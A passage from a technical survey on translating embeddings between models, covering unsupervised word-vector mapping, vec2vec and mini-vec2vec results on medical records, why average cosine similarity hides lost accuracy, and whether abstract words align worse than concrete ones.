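where $\beta$ sets how much similarity of shape counts. In the version without seed pairs, the method calculates all the cosines among the 2,000 most frequent words in each language, sorts the two lists and measures their correlation. The shape term is 1 minus this correlation. The table shows average top-1 accuracy over five runs for Ukrainian–English, in per cent.

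| Training of the English vectors | Ordinary vectors, no seeds | Vectors trained for shape, no seeds | Ordinary vectors, with seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same implementation | 12.6 | 14.0 | 14.4 |
| Different implementation | 4.4 | 13.4 | 11.7 |
| Different implementation, far more news text | 0.0 | 13.6 | 13.5 |
| Different implementation, web text | 0.0 | 13.1 | 10.0 |

The average of 4.4% has a standard deviation of 6.1, about what you would expect if two of the five runs had worked and three had scored about zero. VecMap doesn't always fail, since Bengali–English accuracy fell only from 13.2% to 11.9% with the different implementation. Surprisingly, more English text made the unsupervised results worse. Marchisio and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have changed the English geometry too much for VecMap to match, but leave this question to later research.

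Training vectors to match in shape restored the lost accuracy in all three mismatched conditions. The experiments did not test larger differences between algorithms. *GARI* (2023) describes a later method that trains Arabic vectors to match the shape of English ones, but this method requires seed pairs.

Both approaches require retraining one model with access to the other's vectors, and two companies might not allow that. Also, if the training rewards one model for resembling the other, agreement between them is weaker evidence that they learned the same meaning independently.

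### A few trusted pairs

A short list of trusted word pairs may be more useful than a better unsupervised method when two parties' models were trained with different algorithms. Seed pairs gave high accuracy for every combination of algorithms on which MUSE failed, and in the Ukrainian tests, using them lost much less accuracy than VecMap's unsupervised mode. If both models are English, identically spelled words can serve as the seed pairs, an approach that also worked for mismatched domains.

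The list may not need 5,000 words. Doval and colleagues note that the original VecMap paper used 25 seed pairs. With so few pairs, the matrix $YX^\top$ in the Procrustes formula has a rank of at most 25, so for 300-dimensional vectors it leaves at least 275 directions undetermined. VecMap fills these in by repeatedly refining its dictionary and map, as MUSE does. The initial pairs need to be good because errors in them can spread to later rounds.

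The parties could also keep some pairs out of the fitting to test the map. A map that translated none of 50 familiar words correctly would clearly have failed, but success on familiar words would be little evidence of success on rare ones. Grave and colleagues and Ramírez and colleagues used only the 10,000 most frequent words, and the Hyperwords vocabularies in the five-algorithm experiment excluded any word that occurred fewer than 100 times. In the test with English web text, Marchisio and colleagues found that their unsupervised method had near-zero accuracy on a separate set of less common words.

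## Medical records translated between modern text encoders

Two static word models usually share many words or contain words that are translations of each other, so an unsupervised method can look for matching pairs. Text encoders have no fixed vocabulary, and two collections of text vectors may not have a single text in common. At NeurIPS 2025, Jha and colleagues presented vec2vec, a neural network that translates between encoders even when the collections share no texts. On text like its training data, it matched at least 82% of vectors correctly for every pair of the five main encoders. On hospital records, accuracy between encoders with different backbones was between 1% and 60%, although the average cosine similarity between translated and target vectors hardly changed.

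### How vec2vec works

Each of the five encoders produces vectors with 768 coordinates. GTE, E5 and Stella are built on BERT, GTR on T5 and Granite on RoBERTa. For each pair of encoders, Jha and colleagues embedded one million short passages with the first and a different million with the second. All the passages came from Natural Questions, a dataset of users' questions with answers from Wikipedia.

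To translate a vector $u$ from model A to model B, vec2vec applies three networks in turn:

$$F_{A\to B}(u) = O_B\bigl(T(I_A(u))\bigr).$$

The input adapter $I_A$ and the shared network $T$ convert the vector into a latent space, an internal set of coordinates meant to be the same for both models. The output adapter $O_B$ then converts the result into B's coordinates. Translation in the other direction uses $I_B$, the same $T$ and $O_A$. Training adjusts all five networks together to reduce four kinds of error:

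- The adversarial loss uses discriminators, as MUSE does. Two of them try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and two work in the latent space, where vectors from A and B should be indistinguishable.
- The reconstruction loss measures how much a vector changes when it passes through the latent space and back into its own model's coordinates.
- The cycle-consistency loss, $\|F_{B\to A}(F_{A\to B}(u)) - u\|^2$, measures how much a vector changes when it is translated into the other space and back.
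- The distance-preserving loss compares dot products between pairs of vectors before and after translation, and penalises differences.

The first three losses alone would allow serious mistakes. Suppose both collections contain equally large clusters of texts about contracts and about trees. A translator could swap the two, mapping every contract text to the tree cluster and vice versa. The overall distribution of vectors would still pass the discriminator, and translating back would undo the swap. But the distance-preserving loss would penalise the swap, because contract texts would no longer be close to texts about courts.

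### Results on familiar text and hospital records

Jha and colleagues first tested the translators on new passages from Natural Questions (NQ), with 8,192 candidates for each translated vector. They then tested the same translators, without retraining, on 8,192 patient records from the hospital database MIMIC. The table shows seven of the 14 directions between encoders with different backbones.

| Direction | Cosine, NQ | Cosine, records | Top-1, NQ (%) | Top-1, records (%) | Mean rank, records |
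|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | 0.80 | 0.74 | 99 | 60 | 23 |
| Stella to GTR | 0.82 | 0.75 | 100 | 56 | 18 |
| GTR to Stella | 0.80 | 0.72 | 99 | 27 | 128 |
| E5 to Granite | 0.81 | 0.78 | 99 | 21 | 151 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87 | 0.85 | 95 | 8 | 346 |
| E5 to GTR | 0.74 | 0.66 | 82 | 1 | 1,030 |
| GTR to E5 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 84 | 1 | 1,414 |

Across all 14 directions, average top-1 accuracy fell from 95% to 21%, while the average cosine fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. The cosine dropped by at most 0.08 in any direction.

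The translations of medical records still contained some information, since even the worst direction had a much better mean rank than the 4,096 expected by chance. But a mean rank of 346 would be of little use to the companies in the contract example if they used such a translator to find the other model's version of a clause.

### Why the average cosine hides the loss

From Granite to GTE, the cosine fell by 0.02 while the mean rank rose from 1.18 to 346. The cosine is a poor guide here because all of an encoder's vectors share a large component. Dar estimates that the average vector accounts for about 30 to 70% of the length of each vector in these encoders.

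To see the effect, write each of B's vectors as $m + x$, where $m$ is the average vector and $x$ is what distinguishes one text from another. All vectors have length 1, and $s = \|m\|^2$ is the shared part of the squared length. If a translation gets the shared part right, and its distinguishing part has the correct length and a cosine of $\rho$ with the correct $x$, the full cosine is about

$$\cos \approx s + (1-s)\rho.$$

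Even a translation that carried no information about the individual text ($\rho = 0$) would score $s$, which is also the average cosine between two different texts.

An optimal transport baseline that Jha and colleagues tested makes it possible to estimate $s$ for the medical records. It received both encoders' vectors for the same records and tried to match them, returning a weighted average of GTE vectors for each Granite vector. These averages had a mean cosine of 0.92 with the correct vectors, higher than vec2vec's 0.85, but a mean rank of 3,808, close to random. Since the weights contained so little information about the individual record, returning the average GTE vector every time should also score about 0.92. That score equals $\|m\|$, so $s$ is about $0.92^2 \approx 0.85$. A translator that always returned another patient's record would therefore have about the same average cosine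 as vec2vec.

For Natural Questions, the same calculation gives an $s$ of about 0.72. This estimate is rougher because the baseline did somewhat better than chance there, but Dar's results support it. He removed the average vector before measuring and found a cosine of 0.56 for translation from Granite to GTE. The formula then gives $0.72 + 0.28 \times 0.56 \approx 0.88$, close to vec2vec's 0.87. The medical records are more alike than the Wikipedia passages, which raises the cosine of any plausible answer, whether or not it is correct.

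According to the formula, a cosine of 0.85 on the medical records would mean that $\rho$ is close to zero. But vec2vec ranked the correct records much better than chance, so its translations probably also get part of the shared component wrong, which lowers their cosine with all the records.

Matching can also be good when the cosine is low. Using familiar text, Jha and colleagues translated GTE vectors into the space of a Qwen encoder that is 37 times larger and has 2,560 coordinates. The mean cosine was only 0.50, but 92% of the vectors matched correctly among 1,024 candidates, so the large difference in size did not prevent translation.

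Fitting a translation on known pairs doesn't remove the problem. In *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation*, Yang and Feng (2026) converted satellite embeddings from one software release to another, using a translation fitted on vectors for the same locations in both releases. At test sites, the converted vectors had a mean cosine similarity of 0.962 with the correct ones, but only 28% were closest to the correct location's vector.

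This loss of detail does little harm for some purposes. A classifier that sorts locations into four types of land cover was 91.7% accurate on converted vectors and 93.7% accurate on real ones. At a separate group of sites, however, the converter with the higher cosine (0.902 rather than 0.875) gave lower classification accuracy (59.7% rather than 78.4%). Yang and Feng caution that this comparison has only four test sites and that the two converters differed in several ways, but it still shows that the converter with the higher average cosine can be the worse choice.

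### Possible explanations for the medical results

Between GTE and Stella, vec2vec matched every patient record correctly in both directions, so the records are not too similar for these two encoders to tell apart. The translator's task was easy, though, because GTE and Stella share a backbone and their vectors match equally well without translation.

Jha and colleagues also tested vec2vec on 800 tweets, where accuracy between different backbones ranged from 53% to 100%. Tweets had about a tenth as many candidates as the 8,192 medical records, which makes the test easier. But limiting the medical candidates to a random 800 would still leave about a tenth of the records ranked above the correct one. For translation from Granite to GTE, the mean rank would fall from 346 to about 35, compared with 1.26 for tweets. Medical records remain harder in all 14 directions after the same adjustment.

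Another possibility is that the translators, which were trained only on Natural Questions, work badly on other text even when the encoders represent it similarly. This can be tested on encoders with the same backbone, because their vectors can be compared with and without translation. The table gives results for the medical records.

| Direction | Cosine, untranslated | Cosine, translated | Top-1, untranslated (%) | Top-1, translated (%) |
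|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to Stella | 0.56 | 0.85 | 100 | 100 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 98 | 54 |
| E5 to GTE | 0.69 | 0.87 | 98 | 60 |
| E5 to Stella | 0.35 | 0.75 | 86 | 46 |
| Stella to E5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 59 | 51 |

Translation raised the cosine similarity in every row without raising accuracy. Between GTE and E5, leaving the vectors unchanged works almost perfectly on both kinds of text. Vec2vec learned a different map that was 99% accurate on Natural Questions, the dataset it was trained on, but failed on nearly half of the medical records.

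The low accuracy between some encoders with different backbones also seems to come partly from the translators. Vec2vec matched only 12% of the records from GTE to GTR, but 56% from Stella to GTR. One could find each record's Stella vector from its GTE vector without error, then translate the Stella vector to GTR. GTE's space therefore contains the medical information needed to match at least 56% of the records, but the direct translator fails to use it.

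However, the encoders seem to differ more on medical text. Without translation, Stella vectors matched the correct E5 vectors 99% of the time on Natural Questions and 59% of the time on the records. Some of this decline may come from hubs, which are candidates that lie closest to many different vectors. Optimal transport limits how often the same candidate can be used, and it matched every record correctly when it matched them all jointly.

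If vec2vec's translations of medical records all contain the same error in the shared component, it might help to subtract the average translated vector from each translation, and the average real record vector from each candidate, before comparing them. This would require a sample of medical text but no known pairs. Length might also matter, since the translators trained on 64-token passages and clinical records are often much longer. Jha and colleagues did not test either possibility.

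### Recovering diseases from translated records

Jha and colleagues view these results more favourably, describing vec2vec as robust to text that is sometimes very different from its training data. On the project's website, they call the structure shared by the encoders a "fundamental property of the text embeddings". Part of their evidence is that the translations preserve medical concepts.

The records have labels from a list of 2,673 disease descriptions. The researchers embedded the descriptions with the target encoder and found the ten closest to each translated record. A record passed if at least one of the ten was correct. Between encoders with different backbones, 9 to 36% of translated records passed. With untranslated vectors, which should be meaningless in the target encoder's space, 3 to 20% passed. Translation did better in 12 of the 14 directions.

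When the same encoder produced both the record and the descriptions, the success rate was between 76% and 100%. When vec2vec translated records from Granite to GTE, the rate was 36%, compared with 76% within Granite and 100% within GTE. Translation therefore lost most of the disease information that this test can detect. Translation also lowered the success rate in all six directions between encoders with the same backbone.

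For tweets, the task was instead to identify the topic from a list of 19, and only the closest topic counted. Translated vectors succeeded for 24 to 38% of tweets, compared with 24 to 34% for vectors from a single encoder. Translation seems to have preserved broad topics almost completely, but not the information needed to identify a disease among thousands.

Jha and colleagues point out that vec2vec preserved the meaning of "alveolar periostitis", a dental condition that never appears in its training data, and they take this as further evidence of a universal representation. But the encoders were trained separately on much larger texts, which may well have included the term. The example suggests that a translator can handle a concept missing from its own training data if both encoders already represent it. Jha and colleagues report no separate accuracy for this condition, so it's unclear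 how often the translation succeeded.

Jack, the paper's last author, stated the claim more narrowly on the forum Hacker News. He thought the findings applied to sufficiently large models trained well enough on internet data, and guessed that genetic data would be very different.

### Images, sample size and failed training runs

Jha and colleagues also tried to translate embeddings of Natural Questions text to and from CLIP, an encoder trained on images and their captions. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0% for GTE to 35% for Granite when translating into CLIP's space, and from 0% for GTE to 72% for Granite when translating out of it. Cosine similarity again did not reflect the difference in accuracy, since it was 0.74 from CLIP to Granite and 0.75 from CLIP to GTE.

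GTE's failure with CLIP probably comes from training, since Stella's vectors are easy to match with GTE's and vec2vec correctly translated 61% of vectors from CLIP to Stella. In another test, the researchers translated captions from Granite into CLIP's space and used them to search 5,000 images. The correct image was among the first 16 results for 23% of the captions, compared with 75% when CLIP embedded the captions itself.

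The amount of training data matters too. For translation from GTE to GTR, the researchers kept one million GTR vectors but reduced the number of GTE vectors.

| GTE vectors used in training | Cosine | Top-1 (%) | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.57 | 1 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.74 | 81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.74 | 85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.75 | 92 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.75 | 92 | 2.7 |

Luck may have affected these figures, because vec2vec's training is unstable. With the same backbone, 14 of 15 runs reached at least 80% top-1 accuracy within ten passes through the data. With different backbones, only three of 15 did. Jha and colleagues therefore trained several times from different random starting values and kept the best run, but they do not explain how they identified it. If they used known pairs, someone without such pairs could not select a run in the same way.

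Instability also makes it harder to tell which parts of vec2vec are necessary. Top-1 accuracy for GTE-to-GTR translation fell from 91% to zero when the researchers removed any one of the cycle-consistency loss, the distance-preserving loss or the latent-space discriminators. But GTE and GTR have different backbones, and the complete vec2vec usually fails on such pairs too, so a single failed run without one of these parts is weak evidence that the part is essential.

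### Simpler and more reliable translators

Dar's mini-vec2vec shows that the instability and the need for so many vectors come from the training method. It replaces the neural networks with a nearly orthogonal linear map. Since the two collections share no texts, it starts by matching groups of texts:

1. It subtracts the average vector in each space, divides each collection into 20 clusters, and pairs the clusters so that the similarities between them agree as closely as possible across the two models.
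2. It repeats this 30 times to reduce the effect of wrong pairings, and describes each text by its cosines with the cluster centres. These descriptions are comparable across models.
3. For each of A's vectors, it averages the 50 vectors in B with the most similar descriptions and treats that average as the matching vector. The Procrustes formula then gives a first map.
4. It improves the map by repeatedly translating A's vectors, finding their nearest neighbours in B and fitting the map again. A final round matches 500 clusters instead of individual texts.

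Dar used about 26,000 vectors from each encoder and finished in less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec took between one and seven days on a graphics processor. Top-1 accuracy on Natural Questions was between 96% and 100% in all 20 directions, and almost identical across three runs. From E5 to GTR, accuracy was 96%, compared with 82% for vec2vec. The method occasionally found a poor map between GTR and GTE, but even then accuracy was about 90%.

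Both of Dar's collections came from Natural Questions, so they covered the same subjects. Two companies' document stores might not contain matching clusters, a problem that unsupervised word translation had with parliamentary and medical text. Dar did not test medical records or any other unfamiliar text. Such a test would help explain vec2vec's failure, because a rotation treats every part of the space alike, while a neural network can behave unpredictably on vectors unlike its training data. If a rotation fitted to Natural Questions also matched the medical records, the failure would come from vec2vec's network. If the rotation failed too, even after correcting for the different average vector, it would mean that the encoders arrange medical text differently.

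In *Generalizable and Composable Multi-Model Embedding Translation* (ICML 2026), Yang and Cao derive a bound on translation error that explains why errors grow when the text differs from the training data, when a collection mixes vectors from several models, and when one translation follows another. They also propose a confidence measure based on the geometry of the vectors. This measure could help users recognize when a medical record or legal clause is too unfamiliar to translate reliably, which they cannot tell from vec2vec's output alone.

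Their translator combines several specialised components, each adapted to part of the problem. On unfamiliar text, it outperformed every other method tested across all 90 pairings of ten encoders and all six datasets. Mixing models and chaining translations reduced its recall by 0.5 to 2.6%, compared with 7.2 to 92.3% for existing methods. Recall here means the share of relevant items that appear in the first 100 results. This is a more lenient measure than top-1 accuracy, so a translator could score well and still confuse closely related texts.

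Two companies with English-language models could create pairs by running the same contracts through both encoders, then align the results with a Procrustes map, as Maystre and colleagues propose. They would not need a method that works without pairs. Jack and his colleagues did not test how even a few known pairs would affect vec2vec. Yang and Feng recommend fitting a converter on data similar to what it will convert, and testing it on the actual task. For the contracts, that would mean checking whether a translated clause about estoppel is nearest to its own counterpart or to a similar clause about waiver.

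## Abstract and concrete words

Many terms that parties to a contract argue about, such as "estoppel" and "waiver", name abstract legal relations. If embedding translation works less well for abstract words than for concrete ones like "dog", it could fail on these terms even when the two models share a language, a training algorithm and a kind of text. Most of the evidence on whether abstract words translate less well is indirect, and some of it suggests they don't.

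### Concreteness ratings

Psychologists measure concreteness by asking people to rate words. Marc Brysbaert, Amy Beth Warriner and Victor Kuperman published the standard English ratings in 2014. More than 4,000 people, recruited online, rated about 40,000 words and two-word phrases on a scale from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). The instructions defined a concrete word as one for something you can experience through your senses. A word's score is its average rating. "Telescope" scores 5, "lens" 4.64 and "wavelength" 3.35.

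Raters score words out of context, so "court" gets a single concreteness score for both tennis courts and courts of law. Concreteness differs from imageability, which is how easily a word calls up a picture. In *Predicting Concreteness and Imageability of Words Within and Across Languages* (2018), Ljubešić, Fišer and Peti-Stantić give the example of "torture", an abstract word that still evokes an image.

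### Reasons to expect worse translation

Earlier research found that abstract words occur in more varied contexts than concrete ones. If this variety doubles the typical error from a single example, then by the square-root rule for rare words, an abstract word's embedding would be as noisy as that of a concrete word that appears a quarter as often.

Abstract words also tend to have more complex and variable meanings. "Consideration" usually means careful thought, but in contract law it means what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. Models trained on different text may blend the two senses in different proportions, as with "administration".

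The last reason is that abstract words do not refer to things people can perceive. People who write about dogs in different places are describing similar animals, which should keep the contexts of "dog" similar. No physical object constrains the contexts of "fairness" in this way.

However, abstract words may still have some connection to perception. Shahmohammadi, Heitmeier and colleagues (2022) used captioned images to train a linear map that adjusts GloVe vectors, then applied the map to the whole vocabulary. They compared the vectors with human ratings of how similar pairs of words are. In one test, the correlation rose from 0.43 to 0.55 for the most abstract quarter of the pairs and from 0.40 to 0.59 for the most concrete quarter. Visual information helped with abstract words too, probably through their relations to other words. The original GloVe vectors also did no worse on the abstract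 pairs than on the concrete ones, though this test compares one model with people, not two models with each other.

### Maps from images to words

Vision models offer a way to study the perceptual anchor, because they learn from pictures instead of text. In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues fitted Procrustes maps from 14 vision models to 14 language models. They took the concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They averaged each concept's vision vector over more than 100 photographs, and its word vector over Wikipedia sentences containing the word. They fitted each map on 70% of the concepts and tested it on the rest, with 79,059 candidate words.

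The main measure was how often a correct name was among the 100 nearest words, since a photograph of a vehicle could be called "car", "automobile" or "SUV". The best pair of models was ResNet152, which learned to sort photographs into categories, and OPT, a language model with 30 billion parameters. This pair succeeded for 64.1% of the concepts, while the baselines stayed below 1%. MAE, a vision model that learned only to fill in hidden parts of pictures, reached about 55% with OPT.

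This measure is lenient. Only about one concept in 20 mapped exactly to a correct word, and pictures of carabiners mapped closest to "clamp", "wrench" and "screwdriver". A mapping this coarse would place "estoppel" among legal terms but not distinguish it from "waiver".

Li and colleagues then sorted the test words by number of senses, frequency and dispersion, which is how much a word's uses or images vary. The table gives the percentage of successes for ResNet152 and OPT.

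| Property | Lowest group | Middle group | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of senses (1, 2–3, 4 or more) | 57.2 | 39.6 | 25.4 |
| Dispersion of uses in text | 67.6 | 65.1 | 43.7 |
| Dispersion of images | 70.5 | 63.4 | 58.4 |
| Frequency (rank beyond 100,000, 10,000–100,000, top 10,000) | 64.0 | 56.1 | 24.7 |

Words with many senses and words with widely scattered uses aligned much worse. Image dispersion had a smaller effect, and the results were mixed with one family of vision models.

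### How dispersion and polysemy lower accuracy

Dispersion is the average cosine distance between all pairs of a concept's vectors. For $n$ vectors $v_1, \dots, v_n$, one per photograph or sentence, it is

$$d = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(v_i,v_j)\bigr).$$

Suppose each vector has length 1 and consists of a part common to all uses of the word plus an independent deviation. The cosine between two uses then comes only from the common part, so the squared length of that part is about $1-d$, and the deviations account for the remaining $d$. Averaging over $n$ uses divides the variance of the deviations by $n$, which gives

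$$\frac{\text{noise}}{\text{signal}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{d}{(1-d)\,n}}.$$

A word with a dispersion of 0.6 therefore needs six times as many sentences as a word with a dispersion of 0.2 to get an equally accurate average.

Consistent with this account, He, Trott and Khosla (2025) found in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* that vision and language models agreed more when the vectors of more captions for the same picture were averaged, though the gain levelled off at about ten. Averaging did not help when they shuffled the captions among the pictures. Averaging over more sentences might likewise improve the translation of abstract words with scattered uses.

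Polysemy is probably more harmful in the image test than it would be between two text models. Suppose the photographs show tennis courts, but only a share $q$ of the Wikipedia sentences use "court" in that sense, and the rest are about courts of law. If the two senses point at right angles, the cosine between the blended word vector and the pictured sense is

$$\frac{q}{\sqrt{q^2+(1-q)^2}},$$

which is 0.71 when $q$ is one half and 0.24 when it is one fifth. Two text models that both saw the senses in the same proportions would produce the same blend, and a rotation could match the two vectors exactly. Having several senses hurts translation between text models mainly when their training texts mix those senses differently.

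The frequency result is the opposite of the pattern for rare words in the dictionary tests and in the comparison of current language models. This may be because common words usually have more senses, since accuracy for the 10,000 most frequent words was almost the same as for words with four or more senses. Rare names in ImageNet are also often specific phrases such as "coconut palm". Li and colleagues did not separate these influences. "Estoppel" resembles the rare names in having essentially one sense.

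### Words without photographs

This study can't show directly how abstract words behave, because every concept in the main test needed more than 100 photographs. In a second test, Li and colleagues fitted a map on 1,337 nouns and applied it to verbs and adjectives, using the same two models. The correct word was among the 100 nearest for 61.2% of verbs and 57.3% of adjectives. With only 1,690 candidates, chance was below 8%. However, none of the 196 verbs was matched exactly to the correct word, and every word in the test still had at least 22 images.

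Li and colleagues limit their conclusion to concrete nouns and, to a lesser extent, verbs and adjectives. They leave open whether there are areas of meaning that a linear map can't align at all. Their results suggest that abstract words should align poorly if they have more senses and more scattered uses, but this extrapolates from words for things that people can photograph. In September 2025, He and colleagues still left to future research the question of whether concepts like "dog" and "chair" align more strongly than concepts like "freedom" and "justice".

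In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) developed a way to measure how much models agree on a single item. They rotated the vectors of four vision models into one consensus space and measured how far each model's vector for an image lay from the consensus. They also call this distance "dispersion", but it measures disagreement between models, whereas Li's dispersion measures the scatter of one concept's examples within a model.

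The researchers used 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. Vision and language models agreed up to twice as much on images where the vision models agreed with each other as on images where the vision models disagreed. When the researchers built the consensus from three models, an image's dispersion also predicted how far the fourth, left-out model would deviate, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.43.

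Hosseini and colleagues have not yet identified what the images with high agreement have in common, so concreteness is only one possibility. Two of the four vision models are versions of CLIP, which was trained on captioned images, so agreement may be higher for images that are easy to describe. The same method could show whether several language models differ more in how they represent "justice" than in how they represent "chair".

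### The stability of abstract nouns

For text models, the most direct evidence comes from repeated training runs. In *Investigating the Stability of Concrete Nouns in Word Embeddings*, Pierrejean and Tanguy (2019) trained word2vec five times on the same text with the same settings, so that only random choices during training differed. For each noun, they counted how many of its 25 nearest neighbours changed between runs. They did this for two general English corpora and two corpora of scientific papers, leaving out words that occurred 100 times or fewer.

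The table shows the correlation between a noun's concreteness and the share of its neighbours that changed. A negative value means that concrete nouns were more stable. The last column is calculated from the published correlations $r$ between variation ($v$), concreteness ($c$) and frequency ($f$), using the standard formula for holding frequency fixed:

$$r_{vc\cdot f} = \frac{r_{vc}-r_{vf}\,r_{cf}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{vf}^2)(1-r_{cf}^2)}}.$$

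| Training text | Correlation | With frequency held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| British National Corpus, 100 million words | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| Web pages, 3 billion words | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Biology papers, 100 million words | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Papers on language technology, 100 million words | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The adjusted values are approximate, partly because the published correlations may not all cover the same nouns. Still, differences in frequency don't seem to explain why abstract nouns were less stable in general English. The effect is small, since a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3% of the variation in rank. Stability also measures how much chance in training affects a word's neighbours, not how well a map translates the word between models trained on different text.

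The results for scientific papers are more relevant to contracts. In the papers on language technology, the abstract words "recall" and "precision" were very stable, while the concrete words "carrot", "turtle" and "umbrella" varied a lot. The concrete words occurred only about 100 times each, mostly in example sentences, whereas "recall" and "precision" are technical terms with settled uses. Pierrejean and Tanguy conclude that a general concreteness rating may not suit specialised text. In a model trained on contracts, "estoppel" might similarly be more stable than "horse".

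Even in general English, something other than concreteness may contribute to a noun's stability. The stable nouns in the British National Corpus included "kitchen", "sitting-room", "wife" and "grandmother", and the unstable ones included "legacy", "succession" and "coverage". Words for rooms and relatives name things that are easy to perceive, but they also belong to small sets of closely related words, which could by itself keep their neighbours the same from run to run.

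### Concreteness as a shared dimension

Embeddings contain a good deal of information about how abstract a word is. In *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models*, Iaia, Choksi and colleagues (2025) compared five German models with 40 people, who saw three nouns at a time and picked the one least similar to the other two. The researchers used the answers for all 9,880 possible triplets of 40 nouns to calculate how similar people found each pair, then correlated these similarities with those in each model. The correlation ranged from 0.14 for GPT-2 to 0.53 for word2vec.

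They then fitted a regression that predicts a word's vector from its concreteness and subtracted the prediction from the vector. This lowered the correlation with people's judgements by 20.6% on average. Removing word frequency, word length or spelling similarity in the same way lowered it by less than 7.6% in every model.

The result shows that people and models both organise words partly by concreteness, not that they agree more about concrete words. Concreteness was probably more prominent than usual because Iaia and colleagues drew the nouns from a group with an especially wide range of it.

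Concreteness can also be predicted across languages. Ljubešić and colleagues used English and Croatian fastText vectors aligned by a linear map fitted on 500 common words. They trained a model to predict concreteness from the English vectors and applied it to the Croatian ones. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.72 with Croatian ratings, close to the 0.76 they got by training on Croatian.

A map fitted on common words can therefore preserve a word's abstractness without finding the right translation. In the British National Corpus, the nearest neighbours of the 1,000 most abstract nouns had an average concreteness of only 2.37, so a slightly misplaced vector would usually land near another abstract word. For example, translating "estoppel" as "waiver" would preserve its abstractness but get the meaning wrong.

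### Number, time and kinship words in 41 languages

The strongest evidence against a general disadvantage for abstract words comes from Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*. They compared 1,010 everyday meanings in 41 languages, using fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia. They took a word's nearest neighbours in one language and correlated their closeness to the word with the closeness of their translations to the translated word, without fitting a map. They then repeated this in the other direction and averaged the two correlations.

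For example, the nearest neighbours of "beautiful" included "colourful", "love" and "delicate", with similarities of 0.55, 0.53 and 0.51. Their French translations had similarities to *beau* of 0.22, 0.32 and 0.20. "Beautiful" aligned poorly in this direction because the French words were less similar to *beau* and ranked in a different order.

Concreteness had no statistically significant relation to alignment ($p = 0.33$). Words for numbers, periods of time and close relatives aligned best, with scores between 0.49 and 0.84. The abstract word "sad" scored 0.32, lower than "dog" (0.37) but higher than "water" (0.28), "feather" and "branch" (both 0.12). For comparison, when Thompson and colleagues aligned English with itself using two different collections of text, the average score was 0.53, and words ranged from 0 for "rustle" to 0.98 for "thirty".

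They attribute the high scores to the tight internal structure of these groups. Words for close relatives differ mainly by gender and generation, and "five" and "ten" are related in much the same way in every language that shares a counting system. Numbers and periods of time show that abstract words can align very well if they belong to such a group. Kinship words are a less clear example, because Pierrejean and Tanguy count "wife" and "grandmother" as concrete.

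Some legal terms may benefit from the same kind of structure. "Lessor" and "lessee", for instance, are the two sides of one relation, like "parent" and "child". The positions of terms without such a counterpart may be less constrained in the embedding space.

Polysemy lowered alignment here as well. The Hungarian word *hét* means both "seven" and "week", so its contexts differ from those of either English word. Alignment was also lower when a word was much more frequent in one language than in the other.

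Abstractness could still harm alignment despite the lack of a relation with concreteness, because the sample consists of common, easily translated meanings, and high scores for number and time words could offset low scores for other abstract words. By contrast, *Local similarity and global variability characterize the semantic space of human languages* (Lewis et al., 2023) found that concrete meanings vary less than abstract ones across 35 languages. Both studies also found that alignment depends on cultural and geographical distance, which would matter much less for two models of English.

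### Frequency and polysemy held fixed

No one has tested whether abstract words translate less accurately between two text models when frequency and number of senses are equal. The results from repeated training suggest that abstractness has a small effect at equal frequency in general English, but they don't control for the number of senses. Li and colleagues examined senses and frequency separately, and only for words with pictures. Comparisons across languages give conflicting results on whether concreteness matters at all.

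A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could choose pairs of words with similar frequencies and equal numbers of senses but different concreteness ratings. They could then fit a map between two English models on other words and compare its accuracy on the abstract and concrete members of each pair. The Brysbaert ratings provide concreteness scores, and BabelNet, the multilingual dictionary that Li and colleagues used, provides the number of senses. Researchers should also record whether each word belongs to a tightly structured group, such as number words, because these groups could otherwise hide a difference between abstract and concrete words.

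The researchers would also have to decide whether to hold variety of context fixed. If abstract words translate badly because people use them in more varied contexts, matching abstract and concrete words on variety would remove the effect under study. Companies that only want to know which contract terms are at risk would need to know the overall effect, but to reduce the risk they would need to know its cause. More examples should help if varied contexts make the vectors noisy, and comparing whole clauses should help if the vectors blend several senses. Neither would help if the two models had learned different uses of the word.

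## Sixteen language models compared on broad and fine distinctions

Comparing whole clauses should help with words that have several senses. But two models could both place clauses about liability far from clauses about delivery dates and still disagree on which two liability clauses are most alike. In *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, Jialin Wu and Meenakshi Khosla found that models agree much better on broad distinctions between sentences than on fine ones.

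The study covers 16 openly available models, which form 120 pairs. Eight are encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, most of which learned by filling in hidden words. Two are versions of GPT-2, which learned to predict the next word. The other six are newer next-word models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Wu and Khosla gave every model the same English sentences and averaged each sentence's token vectors from the second-to-last layer.

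### Agreement among near and distant sentences

The comparison starts with representational similarity analysis (RSA), which needs no map between the models. For each model, RSA measures the distance between every pair of sentences and ranks the pairs from closest to farthest. It then correlates the two models' rankings. A score of 1 means both models rank the pairs in the same order.

With 10,000 sentences there are almost 50 million pairs, and most of them join sentences on unrelated subjects. Ordinary RSA therefore mainly measures agreement on broad distinctions. Wu and Khosla added a weight $W_{ij}$ for each pair, so that they could count only pairs of similar sentences:

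$$r_W = \frac{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)(v_{ij}-\bar v)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(u_{ij}-\bar u)^2\;\sum_{i<j} W_{ij}(v_{ij}-\bar v)^2}}.$$

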